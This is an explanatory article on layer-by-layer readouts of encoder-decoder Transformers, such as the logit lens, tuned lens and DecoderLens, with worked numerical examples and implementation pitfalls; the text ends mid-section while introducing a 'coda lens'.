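# Layer-by-layer readouts of encoder-decoder Transformers

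## What can be read inside an encoder-decoder Transformer?

An encoder-decoder Transformer is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a German one or a recording into a transcript. The encoder processes the whole input and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each input position. The decoder writes the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already written. Both are stacks of layers, and a user sees only what comes out of the top of the decoder. The vectors computed before that point are called hidden states. A readout is any procedure that turns a hidden state into a prediction or a piece of text, so that a researcher can see at which layer an answer first appears and what appeared in its place at earlier layers.

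A few models recur in this research. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for translation, with six layers in each half and 512 numbers in each vector. T5 is a Google model that treats every task as text in, text out, and Flan-T5 is T5 after further training on instructions. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) studied three sizes of Flan-T5, from 0.78 to 11.3 billion parameters, all with 24 layers. Meta's NLLB-200 translates between 200 languages. Its 600-million-parameter version has 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens (*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, 2026). Whisper is OpenAI's speech recogniser; its encoder takes in audio and its decoder outputs text. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) examined a version with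 32 layers in each half and about 1.5 billion parameters.

### One sentence through the model

Suppose that the 2017 model translates "The dog sleeps" as "Der Hund schläft" and, for simplicity, that every word is one token. For each source token, the model looks up a 512-number vector, called the embedding, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position, so three vectors enter the first encoder layer.

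That layer has two sub-layers. In the first, self-attention, each position gathers information from all the others. The model compares the position's query vector with a key vector from every position, and a softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that sum to one. The position then receives the weighted sum of the value vectors. The second sub-layer is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. After six such layers there are still three vectors, one per source word, but the one at "sleeps" can now reflect that a single dog is sleeping. These three vectors are the final encoder output.

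Now the decoder. Say it has already written "Der" and has to produce "Hund". Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sub-layer Functionalities of Transformer Decoder*, write the work of decoder layer $n$ as three steps:

$$C^n = \mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{Att}(Q_d^n, K_d^n, V_d^n) + L^{n-1}\big)$$

$$D^n = \mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{Att}(C^n, K_e^N, V_e^N) + C^n\big)$$

$$L^n = \mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{FFN}(D^n) + D^n\big)$$

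Here $L^{n-1}$ is the state from the layer below, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. The first step is self-attention over the decoding history, meaning the tokens already written (so far a start marker and "Der"). A mask hides all later positions. The second step is cross-attention, where the query comes from the decoder state and the keys and values come from the encoder output. If most of the attention weight falls on "dog", the output is mostly the encoder's vector for "dog", transformed by that layer's value matrix. The third step is again a feed-forward network.

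After the top layer comes the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The model takes the dot product of each row with the final state, which gives every token a score, or logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With "Hund" on top, the decoder can write "Hund", and the decoder stack runs again for the next word. (In practice many systems keep several candidate translations alive at once, which changes nothing about the layers.)

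The capital $N$ in the second equation stands for the top encoder layer, whatever $n$ is. Every decoder layer attends to the same final encoder output, though many people picture encoder layer 1 feeding decoder layer 1 and so on upwards. The first decoder layer already has access to the fully processed source sentence, so when the right word appears only at layer 5, the delay must come from the decoder. For instance, a query in a lower layer may have been too vague to pick out the right source word.

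### Why a half-finished state can yield a prediction

Each of the three equations contains a plus sign, and readouts depend on it. A sub-layer does not replace the state it receives. It computes something and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running state the residual stream and describe it as the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far:

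$$h_\ell = h_0 + \Delta h_1 + \Delta h_2 + \dots + \Delta h_\ell$$

The states after decoder layers 3 and 6 are vectors of the same length, and they differ only by what layers 4, 5 and 6 added. A researcher can therefore apply the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to the state after an earlier decoder layer, such as layer 3. This method, called the logit lens, requires no training.

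Equal length alone would not make the result meaningful, though. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020), the blogger who introduced the logit lens, describes an imaginary network that does the same computation as GPT-2 (a decoder-only language model) but rotates its vectors in some arbitrary way at each layer. The network would lose no information, yet applying the unembedding to its intermediate vectors would produce gibberish. Adding each layer's output to its input makes such rotations less likely. A layer that computes $x + f(x)$ can easily leave $x$ unchanged, but to rotate the whole state, $f$ would have to cancel the old vector and write the new one in its place. nostalgebraist adds that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one big one. These are reasons to expect a common coordinate system across layers, but they do not guarantee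 one, and a later layer can still erase what an earlier one wrote.

Elhage and colleagues derived their account of this sum for decoder-only models and set layer normalisation aside. The 2017 design normalises after every addition, as the LN around each equation shows. This rescales the accumulated state three times per decoder layer, so the plain sum is only an approximation. T5 and Whisper normalise the copy that each sub-layer takes in and leave the stream itself unchanged, so the sum holds until the final normalisation.

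### Iterative refinement, as a hypothesis

A common coordinate system makes early readings possible, but it doesn't guarantee that they approach the final answer step by step. That separate claim comes from work on image classifiers with residual connections (ResNets). *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) traces today's lenses back to two papers on ResNets.

The first is by Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They proposed that groups of successive layers in a residual network refine the same features. The usual view at the time was that each layer builds a new, more abstract representation from the one below, in which case removing a layer should severely damage the network. This happens in an ordinary 15-layer network, where error on a ten-class image task rises to about 90%, which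 is chance. But removing a layer from a residual network lowers accuracy only slightly, and even shuffling some of its layers does limited harm. On Greff and colleagues' account, the first layer in a group gives a rough estimate $a_i^1$ of a final value $A_i$ and the later layers improve it, so the error $a_i^k - A_i$ should average zero at every layer $k$ while its spread shrinks. They checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet, whose layers fall into four such groups. The first three groups behaved as predicted, but the fourth systematically underestimated its final values.

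Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a reason why training might produce such behaviour. Write a block as $h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)$ and expand the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the quantity that training pushes down, to first order:

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

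The final loss falls when the terms of the sum are negative, meaning that each block's output points downhill on the loss from the current state. Each block then acts a bit like one step of gradient descent on the hidden state. The approximation holds only for small steps, and Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the upper blocks took small steps but the lowest often did not. In two of the four networks, the first block changed the state by up to twice the state's length, and removing that block ruined the network's performance. They concluded that low blocks mostly build representations and high blocks mostly refine them. They also, in effect, took a readout after each block in the last stage by attaching the classifier there, and found that accuracy rose gradually.

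It is unclear how much of this carries over to a translation decoder, because a decoder draws on the source again at every layer, through cross-attention. An image classifier receives all of its input at the first layer, so its upper layers can only rework what is already there. If a decoder's top-ranked token changes from "Mann" to "Hund" at layer 4, the layer may have refined an estimate, or it may have introduced the noun for the first time. Layer-by-layer readouts can test the refinement idea by showing whether the final top token climbs steadily through the ranks or jumps, but a steady climb can't be assumed. GPT-2 already offers an exception. When nostalgebraist gave it a passage in which the next word was plainly a repeat of the earlier word "plasma", that word ranked first only in the very last layers.

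### What each position is supposed to predict

Before interpreting any reading one has to know which token was due at that position, and here the decoder's offset causes confusion. Vaswani and colleagues shift the output by one place, so that the prediction at a position can depend only on earlier output tokens:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token going in | start marker | Der | Hund | schläft |
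| Token to predict | Der | Hund | schläft | end marker |

The state at position 2 begins as the embedding of "Der" and has to end as something that the unembedding turns into "Hund". In the early layers it may still look like "Der". This is especially likely at the very bottom of the 2017 model, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Reading the embedding of "Der" then means comparing it with every token's embedding, and the best match will usually be "Der" itself. Seeing "Der" at position 2 in a low layer therefore doesn't show that "Der" was a candidate for the next word.

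Low layers do not always return their input. In GPT-2, which also uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to predict them, nostalgebraist found that the input token mostly disappears from the top of the ranking right after the first layer. It often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000 tokens, and sometimes much closer to the top. Each encoder-decoder model has to be checked separately for this behavior. It may differ from GPT-2 because its decoder can draw on the source sentence, while GPT-2 has to carry all the information it needs in one stack.

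A researcher can read the model's states while it writes its own translation, or can feed it a reference translation and have it predict the next reference token at every position. The second procedure, called teacher forcing, covers all positions in a single pass and allows two models to be compared on identical prefixes. But the model might never have written those prefixes itself, and layers tend to be scored by how often they agree with the reference. Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020) used teacher forcing with a six-layer English-German model in *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, and even the top decoder layer ranked the reference token first only 70.80% of the time. Part of the shortfall is surely because a sentence has more than one good translation. How often a layer agrees with the reference also differs from how often it agrees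 with the model's own final choice.

The same experiment gives a baseline at layer 0, the decoder's embedding layer, where no cross-attention has happened yet. The state at position 2 contains only "Der" and a position marker, with no information about a dog. Xu and colleagues trained a linear projection for each layer and fed the result to the model's frozen unembedding. From layer 0, this gave the right next token 13.72% of the time for English-German and 16.26% for Czech-English, roughly what one gets by knowing which words tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues argue from theory that a model that passes its embedding straight to the unembedding can at best learn such pair statistics, like "Barack" followed by "Obama".

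So a decoder reading that gets one token in seven right is not evidence of translation. The floor is source-free only in the sense that it doesn't use the source directly. "Der" is part of a translation of the source, and it indicates that a masculine singular noun is probably coming. In NLLB-200, the target sequence also starts with a tag that names the output language, so even the first position isn't blank.

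### Three different objects

Readouts can measure quite different things. The most common object is the decoder state after a whole layer, the running total $h_\ell$. In the notation of Glazer and colleagues, the logits at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ are $z_t^\ell = E\, r_t^\ell$, where $E$ is the unembedding and $r_t^\ell$ the normalised state. These logits show what the model would output if the remaining layers did nothing. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that this readout can be taken at any position. It does not reliably predict the output, because a token that ranks first at layer 10 may no longer rank highly at the final layer.

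One can also read what a single sub-layer adds to the running total. Since the final logits are (normalisation aside) a linear function of the sum of all contributions, each contribution adds its own amount to every token's logit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this calculation, called direct logit attribution, which multiplies $\Delta h_\ell$, rather than $h_\ell$, by the unembedding. The two readings can disagree without either being wrong. Cross-attention at layer 3 might greatly raise the logit for "Hund" while the running total still gives "Mann" a higher logit because of earlier contributions. Yang and colleagues also read individual sub-layer outputs, but they use a probe, a small separate model that they trained to reconstruct the source or target sentence.

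Encoder states are harder to read because, as Langedijk and colleagues stress, no residual stream connects the encoder to the decoder. The decoder never adds an encoder state directly to its own residual stream. It only takes in weighted mixtures of encoder states, after its value matrices have transformed them. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the unembedding to give meaningful results on an encoder state. An encoder position also corresponds to a word of the source, so it has no next output token to predict. In one small logic-solving model that Langedijk and colleagues trained, the unembedding can't even be applied to encoder states, because the encoder's vectors have 128 numbers and the decoder's have 64. Their method, DecoderLens, avoids these problems by giving the complete decoder the states of an intermediate encoder layer in place of the final encoder output and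 having it generate output from them.

The name DecoderLens makes it easy to confuse with the logit lens, which reads the decoder's layers. In a DecoderLens result, "layer 4" is the fourth encoder layer. The encoder layers above it are skipped, and the whole decoder runs. In a logit-lens chart, "layer 4" is the fourth decoder layer, which works from a fully encoded source, with the decoder layers above it skipped.

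## How is a decoder layer's state turned into a prediction?

The logit lens gives one prediction for every decoder layer at every output position. For a translation model the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a source sentence and an output prefix, such as "The dog sleeps" and "Der", and run the whole encoder on the source.
2. Run the decoder on the prefix with dropout (the random zeroing of numbers during training) switched off. Store the state $h_t^\ell$ after every layer $\ell$ at every position $t$.
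3. Apply the decoder's final normalisation to each stored state.
4. Multiply the result by the unembedding $W_U$ to get one logit per vocabulary token, and turn the logits into probabilities with a softmax.
5. Record the top tokens, their probabilities, the rank of any token of interest, and the entropy of the whole distribution.

In one line:

$$p_t^\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_t^\ell)\big)$$

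Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. In bits, it equals $-\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and about 18 when NLLB-200's 256,000 tokens share it equally.

All the decoder layers run as usual in step 2, and only the reading leaves the upper ones out. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make this exact. Starting from the state after layer $\ell$, the model's real logits are

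$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h^\ell + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{L}\Delta h_j\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero.

The method dates from August 2020, when nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*. The post applied it to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers per state and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its charts have a column for each position and a row for each layer, and each cell shows the top token. In the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the word after "model with 175" is "billion". An early prediction was "million", and the final layer predicted a comma. After "an aut", the lower layers predicted "oreceptor" before the prediction changed to "oregressive".

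A layer's top token gives little information about the other 50,256 tokens, so nostalgebraist also plotted the rank that each layer gives to the model's final choice, and the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one. The KL divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$ is zero when two distributions agree and grows as $q$ gives less probability to tokens that $p$ favours. It isn't a distance, because swapping $p$ and $q$ can change its value. The results also depend on what each layer is compared with. GPT-2's jump away from the input token at the first layer looked far smaller when divergence was measured from the input, as readers had suggested, instead of from the final distribution.

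### A worked example

Take a decoder with four layers, two numbers per state and a vocabulary of three tokens. "Der" has just gone in, and "Hund" is due. The final normalisation divides the state by its root mean square, $\sqrt{(x^2+y^2)/2}$, and does nothing else. The rows of the unembedding are

$$\text{Der}=(2,-2)\qquad \text{Mann}=(1,1)\qquad \text{Hund}=(-1,2)$$

so a normalised state $(a,b)$ gives the logits $2a-2b$, $a+b$ and $-a+2b$.

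| Layer | State | Root mean square | $(a,b)$ | Der: $2a-2b$ | Mann: $a+b$ | Hund: $-a+2b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.5 | (1.4, 0.2) | 2.4 | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | (0.4, 2.8) | 2 | (0.2, 1.4) | −2.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | (−1, 7) | 5 | (−0.2, 1.4) | −3.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

At layer 3, for instance, the root mean square is $\sqrt{(0.16+7.84)/2}=2$, and the logit for "Hund" is $-0.2+2.8=2.6$. The softmax raises $e$ to each logit and divides by the total:

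| Layer | Exponentials (Der, Mann, Hund) | Total | Probabilities (Der, Mann, Hund) | Rank of Hund | Entropy (bits) | KL from final (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.02, 4.95, 0.37 | 16.34 | 67.4%, 30.3%, 2.3% | 3 | 1.03 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 1, 7.39, 2.72 | 11.11 | 9.0%, 66.5%, 24.5% | 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.09, 4.95, 13.46 | 18.51 | 0.5%, 26.8%, 72.7% | 1 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.04, 3.32, 20.09 | 23.45 | 0.2%, 14.2%, 85.7% | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

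The entropy at layer 3 is $0.005\times7.67+0.268\times1.90+0.727\times0.46$, or 0.88 bits. Its divergence from the final layer is $0.857\log_2\frac{0.857}{0.727}+0.142\log_2\frac{0.142}{0.268}+0.002\log_2\frac{0.002}{0.005}$, about 0.07.

A chart of top tokens would read "Der", "Mann", "Hund", "Hund", which makes layer 3 the saturation layer. The "Der" at the bottom is the input token. Only the other columns show that "Hund" climbs one place per layer and that entropy rises before it falls, because layer 2 moves the state away from "Der" without strongly favouring another token. They also show that layer 4 adds by far the longest vector, (−1.4, 4.2), yet changes the prediction least. Most of that vector points in the state's existing direction, and the normalisation removes the extra length.

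### When normalisation changes the ranking

Skipping step 3 and multiplying the raw states by the unembedding gives the wrong probabilities. At layer 1, the logits shrink to 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5, and the probability of "Der" drops from 67.4% to 54.0%. At layer 4, they grow to −16, 6 and 15, and "Hund" gets 99.99% instead of the model's actual 85.7%. The order of the tokens stays the same at every layer, because dividing all logits by the same positive number can't reorder them (as long as the model adds no separate bias to the logits). Top tokens and ranks are therefore still correct, but probability, entropy and KL divergence are not. The states in this example grow with depth, so a chart of these probabilities would show confidence rising partly because the vectors get longer.

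Before dividing, standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the state's numbers from each of them, which can reorder the tokens. For example, the state (1, 1.5) has raw logits of −1 for "Der", 2.5 for "Mann" and 2 for "Hund". Subtracting the mean, 1.25, leaves (−0.25, 0.25), with logits of −1, 0 and 0.75, so "Hund" now ranks above "Mann". In general, subtracting a mean $\mu$ lowers a token's logit by $\mu$ times the sum of that token's unembedding row. The sums here are 0 for "Der", 2 for "Mann" and 1 for "Hund", so the logit for "Mann" falls the most.

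A learned gain can also reorder the tokens. The gain is a set of weights, fixed after training, and the normalisation multiplies each number in the state by its own weight. With a gain of (0.5, 1.5), the normalised state at layer 1 becomes (0.7, 0.3), which gives logits of 0.8, 1.0 and −0.1 and puts "Mann" on top. Layer 2 becomes (0.5, 1.5), with logits of −2, 2 and 2.5, which puts "Hund" on top. The chart now reads "Mann", "Hund", "Hund", "Hund", and the saturation layer moves from 3 to 2, although the states before normalisation are the same. The plots in *interpreting GPT* use GPT-2's normalisation without its learned transformation, so a modern implementation may show different tokens in some cells.

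In Hugging Face's *modeling t5* code, T5's normalisation applies the gain but doesn't subtract the mean or add a bias, so the gain is the only part of step 3 that affects the ranking.

### Errors that come from the code

Hugging Face, a company whose Transformers library many researchers use, lets a user request all hidden states with a single option. What comes back is not quite a list of layer outputs. In the 2020 version of the T5 code from Hugging Face, the loop saves the current state before running each layer. After the last layer it applies the final normalisation, and only then does it save the final entry. A 24-layer decoder therefore yields 25 entries:

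| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | embeddings, before any layer |
| 1 to 23 | raw states after layers 1 to 23 |
| 24 | state after layer 24, already normalised |

Normalising every entry in the list normalises the last one twice. The second division is harmless, but the gain is also applied twice. With the gain of (0.5, 1.5), the two numbers are then weighted 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 3. Another possible error is to take entry 0 for the first layer, which makes every result appear one layer too high. Passing the last entry straight to the output step tests for both errors, because the result must match the model's own logits. If it doesn't, the code for the other layers is probably wrong too. The same option also returns a separate list for the encoder, but the logit lens needs the decoder's list.

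The original T5 has an extra step before the unembedding, which multiplies the normalised state by $d^{-1/2}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the state. For a state of 512 numbers, this divides every logit by 22.6. Omitting this step also leaves the tokens' ranks unchanged but changes their probabilities. A logit gap of 0.1, which makes one token 1.1 times as probable as another, becomes a gap of 2.26, which makes it 9.6 times as probable.

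T5 version 1.1 models, including Flan-T5, should skip this scaling, but for a while the library applied it to every version. A code change had broken the check that tells the versions apart, according to the repair note in SemanticDiff's *Fix T5 v1.1 detection*. The extra scaling would have made Flan-T5's probabilities far too even without changing the top token. The test against the model's own logits would not have caught the error, since those logits were wrong too. Reports of Flan-T5 entropies should therefore state the library version.

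The original T5 also uses one matrix to embed the encoder's input, embed the decoder's input and score the output. When embeddings are tied like this, the lens can use any copy of the matrix. If the matrices differ, step 4 needs the output matrix, and layer 0 no longer has a built-in tendency to return the input token.

Some models have no final normalisation. In fairseq, Meta's toolkit for training translation models, the decoder has one only if it normalises before its sub-layers. In the 2017 design, which normalises afterwards, each stored state has already been through its own layer's normalisation, with that layer's own gain, so step 3 is skipped. Belrose and colleagues note that the logit lens and their own method mainly suit models that normalise first, whose states are more clearly running totals. They left one model out of their tests because it normalises afterwards. The lens is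 therefore less suited to older translation models.

### Control tokens and prefixes

In NLLB-200, the user sets the language tag. Whisper's decoder begins with several control tokens, which mark the start of the transcript, the language, and whether to transcribe the speech or translate it into English. At a position where a control token is due, the lens shows a prediction about language or task that the user's setting overrides, so averages over positions should exclude it. The control tokens also affect the decoder states that follow. Switching the task from transcription to translation for the same recording changes the states at a position, starting at the first layer where that position attends to the task token, so two charts are comparable only if their control tokens match.

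For teacher forcing, the T5 code in the Hugging Face library shifts the reference by one place and uses the padding token as the start marker. A user who supplies the decoder input by hand has to add that marker. Without it, "Der" is in the first position, so there is no prediction of "Der", and every later comparison with the reference is off by one.

One way to get the decoder states for the model's own translation is to generate the translation, then feed the finished text back in as decoder input. Because the mask hides later tokens, a single pass gives every position the same state it had during generation, up to rounding. Storing states during generation also works, but the library normally feeds in only the newest token at each step, so the states arrive one position at a time.

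Even on the model's own output, the written token may not be the one the final layer ranks first. A search over several candidate translations may select a less likely token because it leads to a better sentence, and generation settings can force or forbid particular tokens. It is therefore useful to record the ranks of the final layer's top token, the written token and the reference token at each layer.

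### Why the plain logit lens can fail

If layer 3 in the example stored the same two numbers in the opposite order, (2.8, 0.4), and layer 4 swapped them back, the model's output would be the same as before, as in nostalgebraist's imaginary network with rotated states. But the lens divides by 2, gets (1.4, 0.2), and gives "Der" 67.4%, the same reading as at layer 1, so it would look as though the decoder had gone back to its input.

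Belrose and colleagues found milder versions of this in real models. They compared the covariance of hidden states at different layers of Pythia 12B, a decoder-only language model. A few layers up, two dimensions begin to vary so much that they dominate the comparison. With those two removed, the covariance still changes steadily with depth, so layers that are further apart are less alike. The final layer often differs sharply from the ones before it. This is a problem for the logit lens, since the unembedding fits only the final layer's covariance.

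Setting the sum of later updates to zero is also a problem. If the upper layers add roughly the same vector to every state, whatever the text, then the unembedding was trained only on states that include that vector. Zero is an arbitrary substitute for it, and a state that lacks it may produce nonsense.

One result is that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, both for the final layer and for the lens at each layer, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. An unbiased lens would score zero, even if it were often wrong about individual words. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens scored 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A score of four bits means that the lens gives tokens, on an average weighted towards those the model favours, about a sixteenth of the probability that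 the final layer gives them. For comparison, the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

A lens chart may not show a belief that the model updates from layer to layer, although people often describe it that way. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction, because an opponent could then bet against them and win on average. A lens that always underrates the same tokens fails this condition. Some of the movement in its chart comes from the lens, so a token that rises towards the top of the stack may do so in every sentence.

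In other models, such as BLOOM, a multilingual language model, and OPT-125M, a small one from Meta, the plain logit lens often gave the input token as the top prediction at more than half of the layers. In a translation decoder, this would be the previous word of the output. If a chart shows "Der" up to layer 8 of 12, the decoder might be starting late on "Hund", or the direction for "Der" might only be staying strong in the residual stream while "Hund" builds up in directions that the unembedding doesn't pick out. The logit lens doesn't show which is happening.

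nostalgebraist ran into the trouble with GPT-Neo in 2021 and tried a repair, which was to pass the intermediate state through the model's last layer before the unembedding. This helped only partly. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues still found no interpretable predictions below layer 21.

### The tuned lens

Their own remedy, the tuned lens, puts a small trained correction in front of the logit lens:

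$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h^\ell)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h^\ell+b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate, stretch or mix the numbers in the state, and the vector $b_\ell$ can supply what the upper layers add on average. Each layer has its own $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. In the swapped example, a matrix that swaps the two numbers back restores the correct reading, with $b_\ell$ at zero. The model's weights stay frozen.

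Belrose and colleagues use the model's own unembedding at every layer instead of training new ones. For the largest GPT-2, this means training the $1{,}600^2$ (about 2.6 million) entries of $A_\ell$ for each layer, rather than the 80 million of a new unembedding. They also found that new unembeddings took longer to train and often still gave worse predictions.

Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens. It then minimises

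$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(p^L\,\|\,q^\ell)\big]$$

where $p^L$ is the model's final distribution and $q^\ell$ the tuned lens's distribution at layer $\ell$. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of maps took under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

On 16.4 million tokens, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across models of up to 20 billion parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a predictor is choosing between. The tuned lens was also much less biased, and it worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo too. A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with modestly worse predictions. The predictions worsened more where the states of the two layers varied in less similar ways (a rank correlation of −0.78). This pattern would be expected if the representation drifts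 gradually and the maps correct the drift.

Maps trained on one model also work on related models. Vicuna 13B, for example, is a chat model made from LLaMA 13B. On general text, maps trained on LLaMA and applied to Vicuna were at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than maps trained on Vicuna itself. On conversations, the two sets did not differ significantly.

### Matching the model or matching the reference

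The tuned lens learns to reproduce the model's final distribution. A probe could instead learn to predict the reference token $y$ by minimising $-\log q^\ell(y)$. These two targets would be the same for a perfect model, but they differ where the model makes mistakes.

Suppose a decoder wrongly translates "The bank was muddy" into German with "Bank", the financial institution, when the reference has "Ufer", the side of a river. The state at layer 3 may well contain information about the mud. A probe trained on references is rewarded for using that information and will output "Ufer". But the model may never have used it to choose a word, in which case the probe did the last step of the translation itself, and a chart of its outputs by layer would wrongly suggest that the model had the right word at layer 3 and lost it in a later layer. A readout trained on the model's own distribution isn't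 rewarded for "Ufer" here, because the final layer predicts "Bank".

Belrose and colleagues chose their target for this reason: it gives the lens no incentive to learn anything beyond what the model has learned. A probe that aims at the reference is a reasonable tool for finding out what information a state contains. The trained projection of Xu and colleagues, which they scored by its agreement with reference translations, is closer to that kind of question. (Models trained from the start with a prediction head at every layer are different again, since there the training changes the layers themselves.)

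The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final distribution, but its predictions from earlier layers can still differ from it. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts that contained wrongly answered examples. With the tuned lens, accuracy peaked at about 0.4 to 0.45 at an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer. Each layer's linear map is the same for all inputs, so it can't simply copy the errors that arise in later layers.

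A tuned lens can easily show a token several layers earlier than the plain logit lens. The logit lens shows what the model would output if it stopped at the current layer, while a tuned lens gives the best linear prediction of what the model will output if it continues. If some feature of layer 2 regularly occurs when "Hund" is the top prediction ten layers later, the tuned lens will learn to output "Hund" at layer 2, whether or not the decoder has started to choose between nouns.

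### Causal tests of the tuned lens

Does the forecast rest on features that the model itself uses? Belrose and colleagues tested this by interfering with the states.

In the first test, they looked for the directions in the hidden state that the tuned lens depends on most. To erase a direction, they replaced the state's component along it with that component's average over many texts. Zero would be a poor replacement because the component may never be near zero in normal use. They measured a direction's influence as the KL divergence between the lens's outputs before and after the erasure. An optimiser found the most influential direction, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. They then erased the same directions inside the model and ran the remaining layers.

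At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction in the results mattered to the lens but not to the model, as would be expected for some directions if the lens relied on irrelevant correlations. However, directions with almost no effect on the lens still changed the model's output a little, so the lens misses some of what the upper layers use.

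The second test measured whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at a layer of Pythia 160M and replaced the state's components along them with those from a different, randomly chosen text. Then they compared the shift in the lens's distribution with the shift in the model's. If the replacement doubles the probability of "dog" in the lens, it should have a similar effect in the model. Agreement increased towards the final layer and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

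These findings about directions and averages are good reasons to prefer the tuned lens, but they don't show that later layers use the token ranked highest at a given layer. The agreement was also weakest at low layers, where an early "Hund" would be most interesting.

The same paper adds evidence for the refinement idea that Jastrzębski and colleagues proposed for image classifiers. In Pythia 6.9B, each layer's update points in a direction of decreasing loss at least 95% of the time. The update aligns only slightly with the direction of steepest descent, with a cosine that never exceeds 0.05 in absolute value (1 would be perfect alignment). This is still far more than random vectors of the same dimension would give. Deleting any single layer except the first barely raised the perplexity.

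### From language models to translation decoders

GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM, OPT and Pythia are all decoder-only, so none of these measurements involves an encoder or cross-attention. Much of the field, including its software, has the same focus. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers on the inner workings of language models, defines its terms specifically for decoder-only models. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) provides software for Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 that captures states at four points in each layer, around self-attention and the feed-forward network. A translation decoder also has a cross-attention sub-layer between those two, and a user would have to add the capture points for it.

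The same formulas apply to a translation decoder, since it also ends in an unembedding, but the errors may differ in size. The bias of 4 to 5 bits in GPT-Neo is not an estimate for NLLB-200. Since the models above also differed (GPT-2 was readable, BLOOM mostly was not), it seems best to measure the bias separately for each decoder. This is easy to do because it requires only text and the model.

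A tuned lens for a translation model should be trainable without reference translations. The target is the model's own final distribution, so source sentences and the model's own output are enough. For a multilingual decoder, training also involves choosing a mix of output languages, a choice with no counterpart in GPT-2. The decoder writes in many languages through the same layers, and a map trained mostly on German output may learn a $b_\ell$ that favours German tokens. If such a lens shows German words during a Japanese translation, the first thing to suspect is the lens's training data.

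### How the choice of reader changes the picture

Two readout methods can give opposite findings from the same states. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the examples that Pythia 12B learned late in training are also those on which its prediction settles at a high layer. In detecting duplicate questions, the rank correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the stronger correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

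*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies Huginn-3.5B, a decoder-only model that reuses its layers. Text passes through two opening blocks, then repeatedly through a loop of four blocks, R1 to R4, and finally through two closing blocks called the coda. With 16 rounds of the loop, there are 68 points at which one can read a state. The paper examines whether the model works through arithmetic such as (9 + 8) × 2 internally, one step per round, when the prompt tells it to give only the answer.

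They used two readers. The first was the ordinary logit lens. The second, which they call the coda lens, sends the state through the two closing blocks $C$ before the unembedding:

$$z=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(C(\mathrm{Norm}(s))\big)$$

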